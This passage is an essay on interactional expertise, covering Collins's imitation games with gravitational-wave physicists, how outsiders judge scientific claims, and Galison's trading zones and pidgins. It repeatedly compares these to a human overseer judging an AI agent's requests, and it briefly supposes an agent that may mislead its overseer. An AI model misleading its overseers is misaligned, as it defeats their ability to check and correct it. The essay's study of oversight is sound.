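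The sighted judges' result in the last column is a problem for Collins and Evans. Arsal and colleagues had expected sighted judges to do no better than guess when blind people pretended to see, but the judges did clearly better. This may be because seven of the eight blind speakers had been blind from birth, unlike the people Collins and Evans had tested. Another possible explanation is that the judges simply recognized people who talked like themselves. Most of the judges and most of the sighted speakers were students, while the blind speakers were on average twenty years older than the sighted ones.

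Length may have helped judges identify the sighted pretenders too. Genuine descriptions by blind people averaged 338 words and the imitations 184, so a judge could have done reasonably well by trusting the longer descriptions. The judges also tended to accept descriptions as genuine, and only 59% of their decisions were right. An overseer who reads an agent's request without asking questions is in a similar position.

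### Collins poses as a physicist

Collins took the test in the mid-2000s, towards the end of his ten most intensive years among gravitational-wave physicists. One of the physicists emailed seven technical questions to him and to another physicist, through a go-between who concealed their addresses. Nine more physicists then read both sets of answers, knowing that one set came from Collins. Seven said they could not tell which, and two mistook Collins's answers for the physicist's.

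The journal Nature reported this under the headline "Sociologist fools physics judges". Collins (2017), in *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics*, objects that it demonstrated real understanding and was not a hoax. He told Scientific American that he had never seen the questions before and that they frightened him, but that he found he could work out the answers. If so, he was doing more than repeating what he had heard physicists say.

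The conditions favoured Collins. Nobody asked personal questions, such as who had supervised the player's doctorate. The organizers edited out obvious signs of style, and the judges had to concentrate on the substance of the answers. These restrictions are reasonable, since recognizing a sociologist by his prose doesn't test his knowledge of physics. The ban on mathematical questions is harder to defend. The Physics World reviewer asked an experimental gravitational-wave physicist about it, and he replied that mathematics was of course central to his work. Collins and Evans reply that physicists don't calculate in meetings or when they referee papers. That justifies the game as a test of whether someone could take part in a meeting, but physicists can also go back to their offices afterwards and check the equations.

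The result also depends on a single pair of players. If the physicist who answered alongside Collins wrote weak answers, all nine judges faced the same misleading comparison. A judge who says she cannot tell two people apart may also just be cautious.

Plaisance and Kennedy (2014), in *A Pluralistic Approach to Interactional Expertise*, worried that passing the game had become the mark of interactional expertise, which would exclude people who know useful things about a field but could never pass as members. Collins and Evans deny that they made it a requirement. Most of their results are pass rates for groups, which don't measure any one person's fluency, and few people could match the time Collins put in. They suggest using the game as a thought experiment instead. Someone who claims to be fluent should ask whether she could pass if the questions kept to technical substance. If she couldn't,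 as will usually be the case, she should ask which kinds of question she would fail and whether those gaps undermine what she wants to say. An overseer could do this for each type of request she handles.

### The 2015 test

By 2015 Collins was going to about one physics meeting a year, and he wanted to know whether his expertise had faded. A professor of physics at Cardiff set eight new questions:

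1. Two pairs of neutron stars, identical in every respect, merge one second apart. Could physicists separate the overlapping signals by matched filtering, which compares the data with predicted waveforms?
2. What kinds of noise would a proposed detector called the Einstein Telescope reduce by being underground and very cold?
3. An alert reaches astronomers a day after a brief event. What sort of telescope should they use to follow it up?
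4. Could a single LIGO detector reveal the position and distance of a source that emits continuously?
5. What principle do laser detectors share with pulsar timing arrays, which look for gravitational waves in the timing of regular pulses from distant stars?
6. How would ten times more laser power change a detector's sensitivity at different frequencies?
7. Detectors run for five years and find nothing, despite a supernova in our galaxy, 200 short gamma-ray bursts and four sudden changes in the spin of pulsars. What follows?
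8. Two detectors can see merging pairs of stars equally far away, but one is more sensitive and the other works down to a lower frequency. Would they measure a merging pair equally well?

Nine people answered. Besides Collins, there were three gravitational-wave physicists, three astronomers and astrophysicists from the same department, and two social scientists who knew Collins's work and this kind of test. Markers received the 72 answers in random order and scored each from 1 to 4. A score of 4 meant that the writer knew gravitational-wave physics, 3 that the writer understood it, 2 that the answer was unconvincing, and 1 that the writer did not know the subject. The maximum for eight answers was therefore 32. Collins reports these rounded averages:

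| Who answered | Marked by 4 other gravitational-wave physicists | Marked by 2 social scientists who knew his work | Marked by 2 other social scientists | Marked by Collins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 27 | 19 | 23 |
| 3 physicists from other fields | 19 | 23 | 17 | 13 |
| 2 social scientists | 17 | 20 | 19 | 11 |
| Collins | 25 | 27 | 20 | 28 |

The physicists gave Collins marks close to the specialists' and much better than everyone else's. This design is also better than the earlier one because it included several specialists for comparison and let markers rate the quality of each answer on a scale.

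The physicists from other fields did surprisingly badly, averaging 2.4 per answer, just above "unconvincing". The social scientists averaged 2.1. Yet the best of these physicists had been going to seminars on gravitational waves for years, had read papers on them for review and policy committees, and worked on instruments in a neighbouring part of astronomy. Collins concludes that there are no general "science experts in white coats". An overseer with a technical background in a nearby field could therefore be much further from fluency than she expects.

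Collins did better than he had feared, but his marking showed where he had fallen behind. He gave himself 28 and the physicists only 23. He recognized just two of his own answers, which he had written four months earlier, though he would naturally agree with his own opinions. When he reviewed his lowest marks for the physicists, he found that he had made one careless mistake and misunderstood two answers, including one about gravity gradients, where he had not kept up with the field. With those marks corrected, and allowing for his strictness, he thought he would have given them 25 or 26.

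### Who can recognize an expert

The same table shows how well each group of markers could tell specialists from outsiders. The gravitational-wave physicists scored their colleagues 8 points above the other physicists and 10 above the social scientists. The gaps were 10 and 12 points in Collins's marking, and 4 and 7 in that of the social scientists who knew his work. Social scientists who didn't know it left gaps of only 2 and 0 points, and gave their highest mark to Collins.

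These last markers were educated and read every answer, but they still could not tell which writers knew the subject. Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026) point out in *Large language models eroding science understanding* that in ordinary life people often take fluency as a sign of technical expertise because they have little else to go on. All nine writers could produce a fluent paragraph, so fluency did not help the markers.

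Collins later asked two physicists from a university where gravitational waves were not a major concern to mark the answers too. The first gave the specialists 25, the other physicists 18, the social scientists 18 and Collins 19. The second gave them 19, 18, 19 and 17, which is close to random. These marks do not support the Physics World reviewer's preference for referees from other fields of physics over fluent sociologists. But a physicist refereeing a whole paper has calculations to check, which short answers do not provide. The first marker also saw a clear difference between Collins and the specialists, which is puzzling because the specialists themselves hardly saw one. Collins suspects that this marker was responding to style.

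Most of the groups of markers had only two people, so the exact gaps mean little, and a marker who avoids the ends of the scale will narrow every gap regardless of what she knows. Still, Arsal and colleagues found the same order among 221 judges on a quite different subject, when sighted people pretended to be blind. It seems safe to say that people become worse at recognizing expertise as their own falls, although nobody has measured how steep the decline is.

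Marking other people's answers is the part of these experiments closest to an overseer's work. An overseer who knows as little about the agent's field as the two social scientists knew about physics will see little difference between a sound request and a poor one. The marks given by the social scientists who knew Collins's work suggest that even some familiarity with a field helps, unless they were just recognizing what sort of person wrote each answer.

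She would face two difficulties that the markers did not. Everyone who answered in 2015 was trying to get the physics right, and an expert who may mislead is harder to judge. The markers also only had to judge whether the writer knew the subject, while she would have to judge a proposal. A database engineer who knows her subject thoroughly can still propose a change that would lock nurses out of patient records for an hour, and a marker using Collins's scale might rightly give the engineer a 4. To test decisions, an experimenter would have to give fluent outsiders real proposals, some of them flawed, and count how many of the flawed ones they approved.

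## What a fluent outsider can judge in science

In *Rejecting Knowledge Claims*, Collins describes a paper that a physicist sent him in late 2010. It argued that LIGO could never detect anything because its laser beams travel through a vacuum, and a gravitational wave would affect them only in an insulating material. If the paper was right, a billion-dollar international programme had been bound to fail from the start.

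Someone judging this paper could ask whether its argument was true, whether it deserved any specialist's attention, whether its author was credible, and what funders should do while doubt remained. Imitation games don't separate these questions, but each requires a different kind of knowledge, and fluency helps much more with some than with others.

Interactional expertise probably helps least with judging whether a claim is true. In the 2015 test Collins marked the answers much as the specialists did, so he could usually recognize a correct answer to a question they had already settled. He did worse when he tried to work out some principles of gravitational-wave data analysis on his own. He got into a heated argument with the physicists, and he and Evans later called the attempt futile and perhaps misguided. A fluent outsider is also likely to learn a community's mistakes with its knowledge.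 In *Are experts right or are they members of expert groups*, Collins accepts that experts can be wrong, because he argues that people become experts through socialization and not by holding true beliefs.

### A paper that nobody read

Specialists have to decide what deserves their attention before they know what is true. One physicist told Collins that he had about 800 papers waiting in a folder and would read them if he had the time.

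Joseph Weber's career shows how physicists decide which claims to answer. After most specialists had stopped believing his detections, he claimed that his cheap detectors were far more sensitive than anyone had thought. Physicists would normally have ignored this, but it put LIGO's funding at risk, so they published refutations. Neutrino physicists also considered one of his ideas before rejecting it. In the 1996 paper, Weber and a co-author, Radak, reported that his old detections coincided with gamma-ray bursts, which are brief and very energetic flashes from space. Nobody replied to that paper, and Collins found that nobody else had read it.

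The physicists didn't believe the claim about sensitivity, but they answered it because it might harm them. Whether a claim deserves attention therefore depends partly on its possible consequences. Otherwise, their judgement depended on Weber's history with the field. Nothing in the 1996 paper revealed that history, so the paper could still pass the preprint server's automated screening in 2015.

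Collins and his colleagues think scientists need this domain-specific discrimination even to settle technical disputes. When two laboratories get different results, each can say that the other did the experiment badly. The surest sign of a well-done experiment is that it gives the right result, but the laboratories disagree about what the right result is. Scientists therefore rely on what they know about one another. *Expertise revisited II* (Collins, Evans and Weinel, 2016) lists some of the things gravitational-wave physicists have considered: whether they had worked with the experimenter before, whether he had a history of failures, how he presented his results, how prestigious his university was, and even his nationality.

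Some of these are much better evidence than others. You can learn a good deal about how careful someone is by working with him, but very little from his nationality. A judge who held the Moscow group's nationality against them would have wrongly doubted their sapphire result. An outsider who learns whom a field considers credible may also absorb its prejudices.

### Eight reasons to ignore a paper

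Collins used the 2010 paper to find out how specialists reject work that looks respectable. Its author, whom he calls "John Clapham", worked in the physics department of an established university, and a gravitational-wave physicist who looked at the paper called it professionally done. Collins emailed it to a dozen physicists in the field and asked them to treat it as if a colleague had sent it. Ten replied, of whom five were very senior and three were leading theorists. Two had heard of the journal and one had heard of Clapham. None had come across the paper before or intended to study it further.

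Collins put together eight reasons from their replies and his own knowledge of the field:

1. Their training had directed their attention to other journals and authors.
2. Something about the style was wrong.
3. They had never heard of the journal.
4. They had never heard of the author.
5. They had never come across this paper or similar ones by him.
6. He had little record of scientific achievement.
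7. The journal published a small circle of authors, and the paper mostly cited the same circle.
8. It was a typical attack on the theory of relativity, and physicists had stopped taking such attacks seriously long ago.

The first reason is Collins's own, and the physicists reported the other seven. Collins and Thorne describe the criteria as almost entirely tacit, and add that language models have no access to the conversations in which people learn them. The physicists could state their reasons when asked, and some had simply searched for Clapham on the web, but the reasons are hard for anyone else to use. Collins hadn't heard of the journal or the author either, but he couldn't conclude anything from that because he didn't know which journals and authors a physicist should have heard of. He also couldn't say how much self-citation was too much, and one of the physicists pointed out that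 Collins cited himself about as often as Clapham did. Only the last reason was useful to him. He knew that attacks on relativity were out of date, and from that he correctly guessed how the physicists would react.

Style is just as hard to judge from outside. *Automating the Horae* (2016), a study of how the main physics preprint server sorts its submissions, describes a paper by a researcher at a reputable institution that ended up in the server's low-status "general physics" category. A scientist who read the paper objected to its diagrams, though he did not think the author was a crank. He said that all physicists have such pictures in their heads but know to keep them private or explain them very precisely. An outsider could easily have found the same diagrams helpful.

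These judgements are a little more technical than Collins's label "non-technical" suggests. Several of the physicists drew on physics when they pointed out that Clapham's effect, if real, would have shown up in many other experiments. One senior theorist had ignored papers of this kind only since the mid-1990s, so he had considered them for a long time before that.

LIGO's 2015 detection, made with light travelling through a vacuum, showed that the physicists were right. But the study doesn't show how reliable such judgements are, because Collins chose a paper he expected the physicists to reject and didn't send them a sound paper by an unknown author for comparison. Physicists who rejected everything unfamiliar would have given the same answers. Some of the physicists in the study knew this, and one mentioned the risk of missing an unknown Einstein.

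### Knowing who is speaking

Judging credibility takes continual contact with the people involved. When LIGO's first signal arrived in September 2015, Collins followed the physicists' emails about it. The 104 emails he kept from the first Monday and Tuesday came from 45 people, and he more or less knew only 20 of those people. A few years earlier, he thought, he would have known about 40. He told one physicist that an argument in the emails seemed very weird. The physicist agreed, but said it was perhaps less weird considering who had made it. Collins did not know the person, so he couldn't tell how seriously to take the argument.

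This loss worried Collins more than his mistakes about physics did. He could fill gaps in his technical knowledge with a few emails or phone calls, but getting to know a whole community's abilities and biases takes years. An outsider can therefore still discuss a field's ideas quite well after losing track of whom to believe.

*Relativistic Lighthouses* (2014), a study of how a pair of orbiting stars helped prove that gravitational waves exist, takes the stricter view that only physicists are likely to have much success judging other physicists. Collins's experience suggests something in between. In his best years he knew who was who among the gravitational-wave physicists. But he had never served an apprenticeship in physics as a whole, and Clapham's paper came from outside the small part he knew.

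### Reviewers, managers and activists

Collins and Evans give peer reviewers as an example of fluent outsiders who make useful technical judgements, since reviewers assess work they did not do and often could not do. They argue that peer review would be impossible without interactional expertise. This is plausible, but most reviewers practise something closely related, so it is hard to say how much of their judgement comes from talking with specialists and how much from their own practice. In *Expertise revisited II*, Collins and colleagues admit that they still don't know how to classify reviewers.

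Managers of large projects are a better example because they regularly move between fields. Collins and Gary Sanders, the LIGO project manager who changed his mind about the noise at TAMA, examined such managers' work in 2007. They used the term "referred expertise" for what a manager brings from one field to another. Collins and colleagues later divided it into technical referred expertise and referred discrimination. Someone with technical referred expertise might apply knowledge from high-energy physics to a gravitational-wave detector, and needs to be fluent in the new field to see where the old knowledge fits. Referred discrimination is knowledge of how scientists behave. For example, people who champion a design tend to insist that rival designs won't work and that their own is simple and ready to use. A manager who has heard this many times knows when to discount it, even in a field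 that is new to her.

Managers choose between technologies they could not build, and large projects get finished. But successful managers also have budgets, test results and staff who can check things for them. Nobody has measured how well they would choose if they had only their fluency to go on.

AIDS activists in San Francisco started much further from the science. They objected to the way researchers tested new drugs, including the rule that a drug had to be shown safe before doctors could prescribe it. For people dying of a disease with no effective treatment, a drug with serious side effects could be better than nothing. The activists learned the researchers' language, proposed workable alternatives to the usual trials, and persuaded the researchers to change their methods. Some of the scientists they had opposed later congratulated them.

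Steven Epstein, the sociologist who documented the campaign, thinks political activism was crucial to its success and fluency mattered less than Collins and Evans say. Collins, Evans and Reyes-Galindo (2024), in *Virtual diversity*, reply that activism may have made the scientists listen, but that the activists could not have changed the trials without understanding them well enough to propose something better. Both explanations fit, and we can't tell whether fluency or political pressure mattered more from a single case in which the activists had both. Collins and colleagues concede that Thabo Mbeki got his way on AZT through political power alone.

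The activists also knew how much risk a dying patient would accept, which they could not have learned from talking with researchers. That knowledge bears more on what to do than on what is true. Collins and colleagues now say that the activists became full members of the scientific culture, so their case is weaker evidence for what someone can judge through fluency alone.

### Why Collins did not overrule Barish

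Collins held his own against Barry Barish in their argument about noise, but he did not think this gave him the right to overrule Barish. His reason was their different roles rather than how much each knew. Barish had to act on his judgement and take responsibility for it, while no decision depended on what Collins thought. The scientists building LIGO had already accepted some chance of being wrong, as anyone making a decision must. Collins argued that in a specialized science that affects nobody else, such decisions should stay with the scientists.

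Collins allowed one possible exception. He imagined that strong gravitational waves, combined with living near a power line, caused cancer. The public would then have an interest in whether physicists had been right to reject the claims to have detected waves that strong. Scientists tend to play down their remaining doubts once they have reached a conclusion, and a fluent outsider might be able to draw attention to them. He suspected that interactional expertise would deserve more weight in such a case than it has within the science, though he offered this only as an idea for debate.

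Collins and Evans later explained that in such a case the physicists might describe their uncertainty differently to whoever had to decide, but should not become more inclined to believe in strong waves because people might get cancer. A one-in-a-hundred chance that a claim is true may be too small to justify another experiment, yet large enough to justify keeping new houses away from power lines.

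This relies on a distinction between two phases of a public decision about technology. The technical phase deals with what is known about the world, and relevant expertise or experience entitles people to take part. The political phase deals with preferences and priorities, and people are entitled to take part because the outcome affects them or because they are citizens. Both phases belong to the same decision and can happen at the same time. In a democracy the political phase takes priority, so a government may go against expert advice, but it should not misrepresent what the experts think. Mbeki could have refused to distribute AZT because of its price, or because he didn't want South Africa to depend on Western drug companies. Collins and Evans object that he presented the decision as scientific. They accuse Margaret Thatcher and Ronald Reagan of misrepresenting experts in the opposite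 way, by claiming that economists agreed on their policies when they did not.

The distinction is harder to maintain in practice, because someone has to decide which experts a problem needs. After the 1986 Chernobyl accident, radioactive fallout landed on sheep pastures in Cumbria, in the north of England. Government scientists treated this as a problem of isotopes, soil and vegetation, so they did not ask the farmers, who knew how the sheep behaved. Collins and colleagues consider this a technical mistake. But correcting such mistakes sometimes takes political pressure, as it did with the AIDS trials.

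Collins's reason for deferring to Barish doesn't apply to an overseer, because her job gives her the responsibility that Collins lacked. She has the right to refuse a request, but that doesn't improve her judgement.

### Who should count as fluent

Plaisance and Kennedy want to broaden the term "interactional expertise" by returning to the 2002 definition and including anyone who can interact interestingly and productively with practitioners, whether or not she could pass as one. They argue that scientists often overlook people who have relevant knowledge but no credentials, and that such people are valuable because they question assumptions the scientists share. They think the imitation game favours people like Collins, whose doctorate and university post made it easier for him to sound like a physicist than it would be for a farmer or a patient. The AIDS activists might well have failed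 it because they were so critical of the medical establishment.

Collins and Evans agree that scientists should sometimes listen to more people, but they think the reason is seldom that those people are fluent in the science. The Cumbrian farmers could not talk like radiation scientists and didn't need to. They had their own contributory expertise in keeping sheep, and the scientists should have become fluent enough to learn from them.

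They worry most about people who only feel that they understand, and their example is the controversy over the MMR vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella. In 1998 Andrew Wakefield, a British doctor, publicized the idea that the vaccine could cause autism. His paper in *The Lancet* had wholly inadequate statistics, and the journal retracted it 12 years later. But some parents had seen the first signs of autism in their children soon after the vaccination, and newspapers treated their accounts as equal to the scientific evidence. Enough parents refused the vaccine to cause repeated outbreaks of measles. These parents cared deeply, had read about the subject and had watched their own children, but they could not learn from any of this whether the vaccine was the cause. Children receive the vaccine at about the age when autism first becomes noticeable, so some will show signs soon afterwards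 whether or not the vaccine causes autism.

The example of the MMR parents is a little unfair to Plaisance and Kennedy, who also want interactional experts to speak the field's language and to have spent time among its practitioners. Most of the parents had done neither. Collins and Evans have a stronger objection, which is that Plaisance and Kennedy don't explain how anyone could check who qualifies. People who have misunderstood a subject usually feel that they understand it. Collins and Evans suggest asking whether a proposed definition excludes anyone, and in particular whether it would have excluded the MMR parents. "Interacting interestingly" does badly on this test unless someone other than the outsider decides what counts as interesting.

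The two sides also want the term for different purposes. Plaisance and Kennedy ask who should get a hearing. A generous definition does little harm there, because the scientists can still reject what they hear. Collins and Evans ask whose technical judgement other people should rely on. An overseer's approval decides whether something goes ahead, so the stricter definition is safer to apply to her.

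### Choosing between two experts

Most people who have to rely on experts are not fluent in any sense. The philosopher Alvin Goldman considered their position in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001). He asked how a novice could reasonably choose between two experts who disagree when she can't assess their evidence herself. He found five things she could consider:

- how well each expert answers the other's arguments
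- how many other experts agree with each of them
- what qualified people think of the two, including the degrees and accreditation they have given them
- whether either has an interest or bias that could explain his view
- how often each has been right before

Goldman showed that the number of experts on each side can mislead. Suppose a novice thinks an expert is four times as likely to support a claim if it is true as if it is false. The expert's support should then multiply her odds that the claim is true by four. Support from a second, equally reliable expert who decides independently should multiply them by four again, for a total of sixteen. But if the second expert repeats whatever the first one says, his support should not change her odds any further. The ten physicists who rejected Clapham's paper fall somewhere between these extremes, because they answered separately but had learned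 their physics in the same community.

Goldman and Collins disagree less than their different starting points suggest. Goldman asks what evidence would justify a novice's choice, and Collins asks what contact the novice has had with the experts. But to use Goldman's list, a novice needs to know whose agreement counts and which credentials still indicate expertise, and people learn this through contact. Clapham had a university post and publications, and an experienced physicist from another field who searched for him online saw no obvious warning signs. Some of the scientists who influenced Mbeki had once been leaders in their fields, so their credentials and past successes were misleading.

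In *Transmuted Expertise* (2011), Collins and Martin Weinel accept that people without technical knowledge can sometimes use social knowledge to judge between experts. In the AZT case, a search of medical databases would have found only one peer-reviewed paper from the 1990s arguing that the drug's risks outweighed its benefits, and hundreds taking the opposite view of its use in pregnancy. Someone who knew how science works could have concluded that the controversy was over, without knowing any pharmacology. But this method works only when specialists have put their disagreement in writing. It would have failed with Weber's 1996 paper, because nobody had published a reply.

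Goldman thought that past success might be the novice's best evidence, because some predictions become easy to check. A novice who can't calculate the date of an eclipse can still look up on the day and see whether the astronomer was right. An overseer could similarly keep a record of an agent's successes and mistakes without being fluent in its field. The record would include only mistakes that had already been discovered, and it would be little help in judging a request unlike any the agent had made before.

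## Trading zones and the languages that form in them

An overseer who cannot become fluent in an agent's field might still agree with the agent on a few terms and work within them. Physicists have long worked in a similar way with colleagues whose ideas they only partly share. In *Trading with the Enemy* (2010), Galison recalls that his own account of physics had made such cooperation look impossible, and that he developed the idea of a trading zone to explain it.

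### Three communities in one science

The historian of science Thomas Kuhn held that a scientific revolution changes the meaning of a field's central terms so much that nobody can fully translate the old theory into the new one. He called such theories incommensurable. For example, Newton's followers and Einstein's both used the word "mass", but Kuhn argued that scientists could measure the two kinds in the same way only at low speeds, and that even then they were not the same thing.

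Galison thought this overlooked what experimenters did. During the quantum revolution of 1926 and 1927, they went on measuring spectra and specific heats much as before. He came to see twentieth-century physics as three communities (theorists, experimenters and instrument makers) whose upheavals usually came at different times. He thought this staggering might hold physics together, as staggered joints keep a brick wall from splitting, because one community's practices carried on while another's changed.

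But the three communities had their own journals and meetings, and they often disagreed about what exists and how to prove it. Kuhn had used these same signs to identify groups with incommensurable beliefs. If the communities were as independent as Galison believed, they should misunderstand one another all the time, even when there was no scientific revolution. Galison wrote that he had wanted a picture of physics like a New England stone wall but had ended up with plywood that was coming apart.

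Yet physicists did work across such divisions. In *Trading Zone* (1999), Galison describes an early example involving the mass of the electron. Max Abraham took the electron to be a rigid charged sphere whose mass came entirely from its own electromagnetic field. Hendrik Lorentz thought it flattened as it moved through the ether, the medium that was supposed to fill space. Henri Poincaré added a force to stop Lorentz's electron from flying apart. Einstein assumed nothing about the electron's structure and started from how people measure space and time with rulers and clocks.

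These theorists disagreed about what mass was, but they all thought the same experiments could help decide between their theories. Two experimenters, Kaufmann and Bucherer, used electric and magnetic fields to push fast electrons sideways and measured how strongly they resisted. When Kaufmann's results contradicted Lorentz's hypothesis, Lorentz wrote that he would have to abandon it. Einstein suspected that Kaufmann had made mistakes, but he worked out predictions for the experimenters to test and designed a version of the experiment himself.

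The philosopher Paul Feyerabend had argued that in such cases there are two experiments, one for each theory. He said scientists who saw only one must be mistaken, uninterested in what their theories meant, or able to translate so quickly that they did not notice. Galison looked for signs of quick translation. If Einstein had been switching into his rivals' way of thinking, he should have left some calculations about how charge was spread over an electron, but Galison knew of none, even among the unpublished papers. The theorists could apparently mean different things by "mass" as long as they agreed on what the experimenters should measure.

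### Agreeing on an exchange

Galison found a model for this in anthropology. Suppose I give you a salt shaker and you give me a statuette. The statuette may be a religious object to me and an ornament to you. We only need to agree that the swap is acceptable.

In the Cauca Valley in Colombia, some peasants secretly baptized money. A godparent would hide a peso note in one hand during a child's baptism. The peasants believed that the note, instead of the child, received the baptism, and that if its owner called it by name three times when spending it, it would come back and bring other notes with it. A peasant who bought eggs with such a note in a landowner's shop understood the payment differently from the shopkeeper, but the two could agree on the price.

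In physics, theorists exchange predictions for experimenters' results. A theorist may be almost certain that a particle exists because her theory would make no sense without it. To an experimenter, the same prediction may be just another curious hypothesis to test on the next run of data. They can still agree on what trace the particle would leave in a detector. Galison calls this shared account a thin description, meaning that it leaves out most of what the particle means to either of them.

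One such description explained how to set two clocks to the same time. The first operator sends a signal at noon. If the signal takes two millionths of a second to travel to the second clock and back, the second operator sets his clock to one millionth of a second past noon when it arrives. French military surveyors used this procedure every day to work out longitudes. Physicists used it to define what it means for two distant events to happen at once, and it appeared in philosophical arguments about the nature of time. Poincaré wrote about it for all three audiences, sometimes within a few weeks. Galison sees no reason to say that the procedure belonged to engineering, physics or philosophy and that the other two fields borrowed it.

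### Jargons, pidgins and creoles

Groups that trade regularly often develop a language for it. Galison took his terms for these contact languages from linguistics. A jargon is a few shared terms. A pidgin is a restricted working language built from at least two others, and nobody speaks it as a mother tongue. A creole is a pidgin that has grown rich enough for children to learn as their first language.

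The Motu people of Papua New Guinea used a simplified version of their language to trade pots and sea products for game. From the 1870s, European, Chinese and other newcomers learned this version. When the British established colonial rule, many of their police were not native speakers of Motu, so the police also used the simplified language and expanded it for their work. The men they imprisoned often had high standing at home, and took the language back to their villages. It became known as Police Motu, and eventually people used it in everyday life and on the radio.

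People who simplify a language for outsiders cut its vocabulary, use a fixed word order, drop subordinate clauses and word endings, and avoid sounds that are hard to pronounce. Galison argues that scientific specialists simplify in a similar way when they address another group. They keep the rules for getting a result and leave out proofs, exceptions and connections with the rest of their theory. Experimenters do the same for theorists by reporting what they found without describing every procedure that makes them trust it.

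Some of these languages grow and others disappear. Biochemistry began between two sciences, and students can now train in it from the start, much as children grow up speaking a creole. But some of the pidgins that Koreans and Americans used during the Korean War vanished when the fighting stopped, and "neutronics", a field meant to unite nuclear scientists, engineers and health physicists after 1945, more or less died out. One conjecture is that a pidgin lasts longer when speakers of three or more languages use it, because no single group can then absorb it back into its own language.

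Galison also counts diagrams, computer code and electronic components as parts of contact languages if people combine them by regular rules. Without such rules, a shared thing is closer to what sociologists call a boundary object, which several groups use but each understands in its own way.

### Physicists and engineers build radar

The Radiation Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology opened in late 1940 to develop radar for the war, and employed 3,900 people by the war's end. Its managers organized it by radar component instead of by profession. An electrical engineer sat next to a physicist who had studied cosmic rays, and a former sound recordist for the film company MGM shared a corner with two physicists.

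At first neither the engineers' nor the physicists' methods worked. Radar used microwaves, whose wavelengths are about the size of ordinary electrical components, so a resistor or a copper wire would radiate the energy away. This made the engineers' standard methods for designing circuits useless. The physicists could in principle calculate everything from Maxwell's equations, the basic laws of electricity and magnetism, but the calculations were far too complicated.

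The theoretical physicist Julian Schwinger had to find rules that people could use. Microwaves travelled through the radar set in hollow metal pipes called waveguides. The electric and magnetic fields became extremely complicated near any gap or ridge in a pipe. Schwinger began with a physicist's theory of how such obstacles scatter waves. As he spent more time with the engineers, he adopted their old trick of replacing a complicated device with an "equivalent circuit". An engineer designing an amplifier, for example, can treat the loudspeaker as a few simple electrical components that respond to the amplifier in the same way, and ignore how it produces sound.

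Schwinger did the same for waveguides. He used field theory to work out how an obstacle affected the waves some distance away, then found a simple circuit with the same effect. Engineers could put that circuit into their usual algebra without solving Maxwell's equations each time. This produced a kind of glossary that matched pipe shapes with circuits.

Galison insists that this was not translation. Physicists had not calculated these quantities before the war, and engineers had not built these parts, so neither side had existing terms to translate. In *What can particle physicists count on?*, Galison (1999) adds that the physicists supplied most of the new language's vocabulary and the engineers supplied its grammar, the rules for combining components. By the end of the war, the language had become its own field, microwave physics.

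The engineers' habits also influenced Schwinger's later work. After the war, he returned to quantum electrodynamics, the theory of how light interacts with charged particles. Physicists could use it to calculate first approximations, but when they tried to improve on these, they got infinite answers. The infinities came from processes at extremely high energies, which nobody could calculate or observe. Schwinger treated these processes as he had treated the fields around an obstacle in a pipe. He included their effects in a few quantities that experimenters could measure, such as the electron's mass and charge, and calculated only what an experiment would detect. This method, called renormalization, gave finite and very accurate predictions.

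Schwinger said that his work on waveguides had led him to this approach. Galison checked this recollection against Schwinger's wartime papers and found the same strategy there. Sin-Itiro Tomonaga, who reached similar results in Japan, had also worked on radar and said that it had helped him. But radar work was not the only route to these results, since Richard Feynman developed an equivalent theory after spending the war on the atomic bomb.

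Management researchers Lenfle and Söderlund (2019), in *Large-Scale Innovative Projects as Temporary Trading Zones*, argue that creating a shared language is a central task of any project that brings many professions together to do something new. They contrast the radar laboratory with a project to build a particle detector called the Time Projection Chamber, which ran from 1974 to 1985. Its experts worked in different places and never developed a common language, and serious coordination problems remained unsolved. The project's manager wrote that next time they should build a circus tent to house everyone. Sharing a building probably does help, but we cannot tell how much from two projects, especially since wartime urgency also sped up the radar work.

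### A textbook in two volumes

In the early 1960s, the theorists James Bjorken and Sidney Drell set out to write a textbook on quantum field theory, which describes particles and the forces between them, but ended up writing two. They wrote the first volume, published in 1964, for physicists outside their specialty, particularly experimenters, and the second, published in 1965, for theorists.

The first volume teaches people to calculate with Feynman diagrams, which are simple drawings of particles meeting and parting. Each part of a drawing stands for a factor in a formula. For example, an internal line for a spinless meson with momentum q and mass μ contributes the factor i/(q² − μ² + iε), where ε is a very small positive number. An experimenter who wants to know how often electrons deflect photons in a certain direction can draw the diagrams, write down the factors, work out the integral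 and compare the answer with her data.

The calculations in this volume are not easy, and Galison points out that some are more elaborate than the proofs in the second. The first volume leaves out most of the reasons why the rules work. For example, it states that two electrons can never be in the same state, while the second proves this from more basic principles. The second volume also proves that the answers stay finite however accurately someone calculates them, and it explores problems that ordinary Feynman diagrams cannot handle.

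Even the main symbol, ψ, means different things in the two volumes. In the first, it is the wave function of a single particle, which physicists use to calculate where the particle is likely to be. In the second, it is an operator that can create or destroy particles at every point in space and time. An experimenter and a theorist who had each read only one volume would disagree about what the theory describes, but they would get the same number for the photons.

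Galison calls the first volume an attempt to create a stable pidgin. It is closer to the simplified Motu that native speakers first offered to outsiders in his example from Papua New Guinea, because theorists wrote all of it and experimenters only learned it. But this makes it a better guide to what an overseer might receive from an agent, which could also give her a simplified version of its reasoning that she had no part in designing. She could follow the rules correctly and still not know when they stopped working. Bjorken and Drell were not sure that their simplified version was the lesser one, because they thought its rules might outlast the theory they had derived them from.

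### A disagreement about one number

The smallest trading zone Galison describes consisted of a single number. Geometers had long wanted to count the curves on a quintic threefold, a shape defined by an equation of degree five, with three dimensions that are each measured in complex numbers. The simplest curves on it are 2,875 straight lines. In 1986 mathematicians counted 609,250 curves of degree two. Two Norwegians, Geir Ellingsrud and Stein Arild Strømme, then wrote a computer program to count the curves of degree three and got 2,682,549,425.

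Meanwhile, Philip Candelas and three other physicists were working on string theory, in which the basic constituents of matter are tiny vibrating strings. They got 317,206,375, less than an eighth of the mathematicians' number. Galison dates the disagreement to 1990, but according to an account quoted in *Forgotten Motives* (2014), the two groups announced their results at a meeting in Berkeley in 1991.

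The physicists had not counted any curves. They relied on mirror symmetry, a conjecture that shapes like this one come in pairs and that string theory gives the same physics on both. A problem that is very hard on one shape can be much easier on its partner. Morrison, in *Mirror symmetry and rational curves on quintic threefolds*, a guide written for mathematicians soon afterwards, explains how the numbers came out. The calculation on the partner shape gives a series that begins

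5 + 2,875q + 4,876,875q² + …

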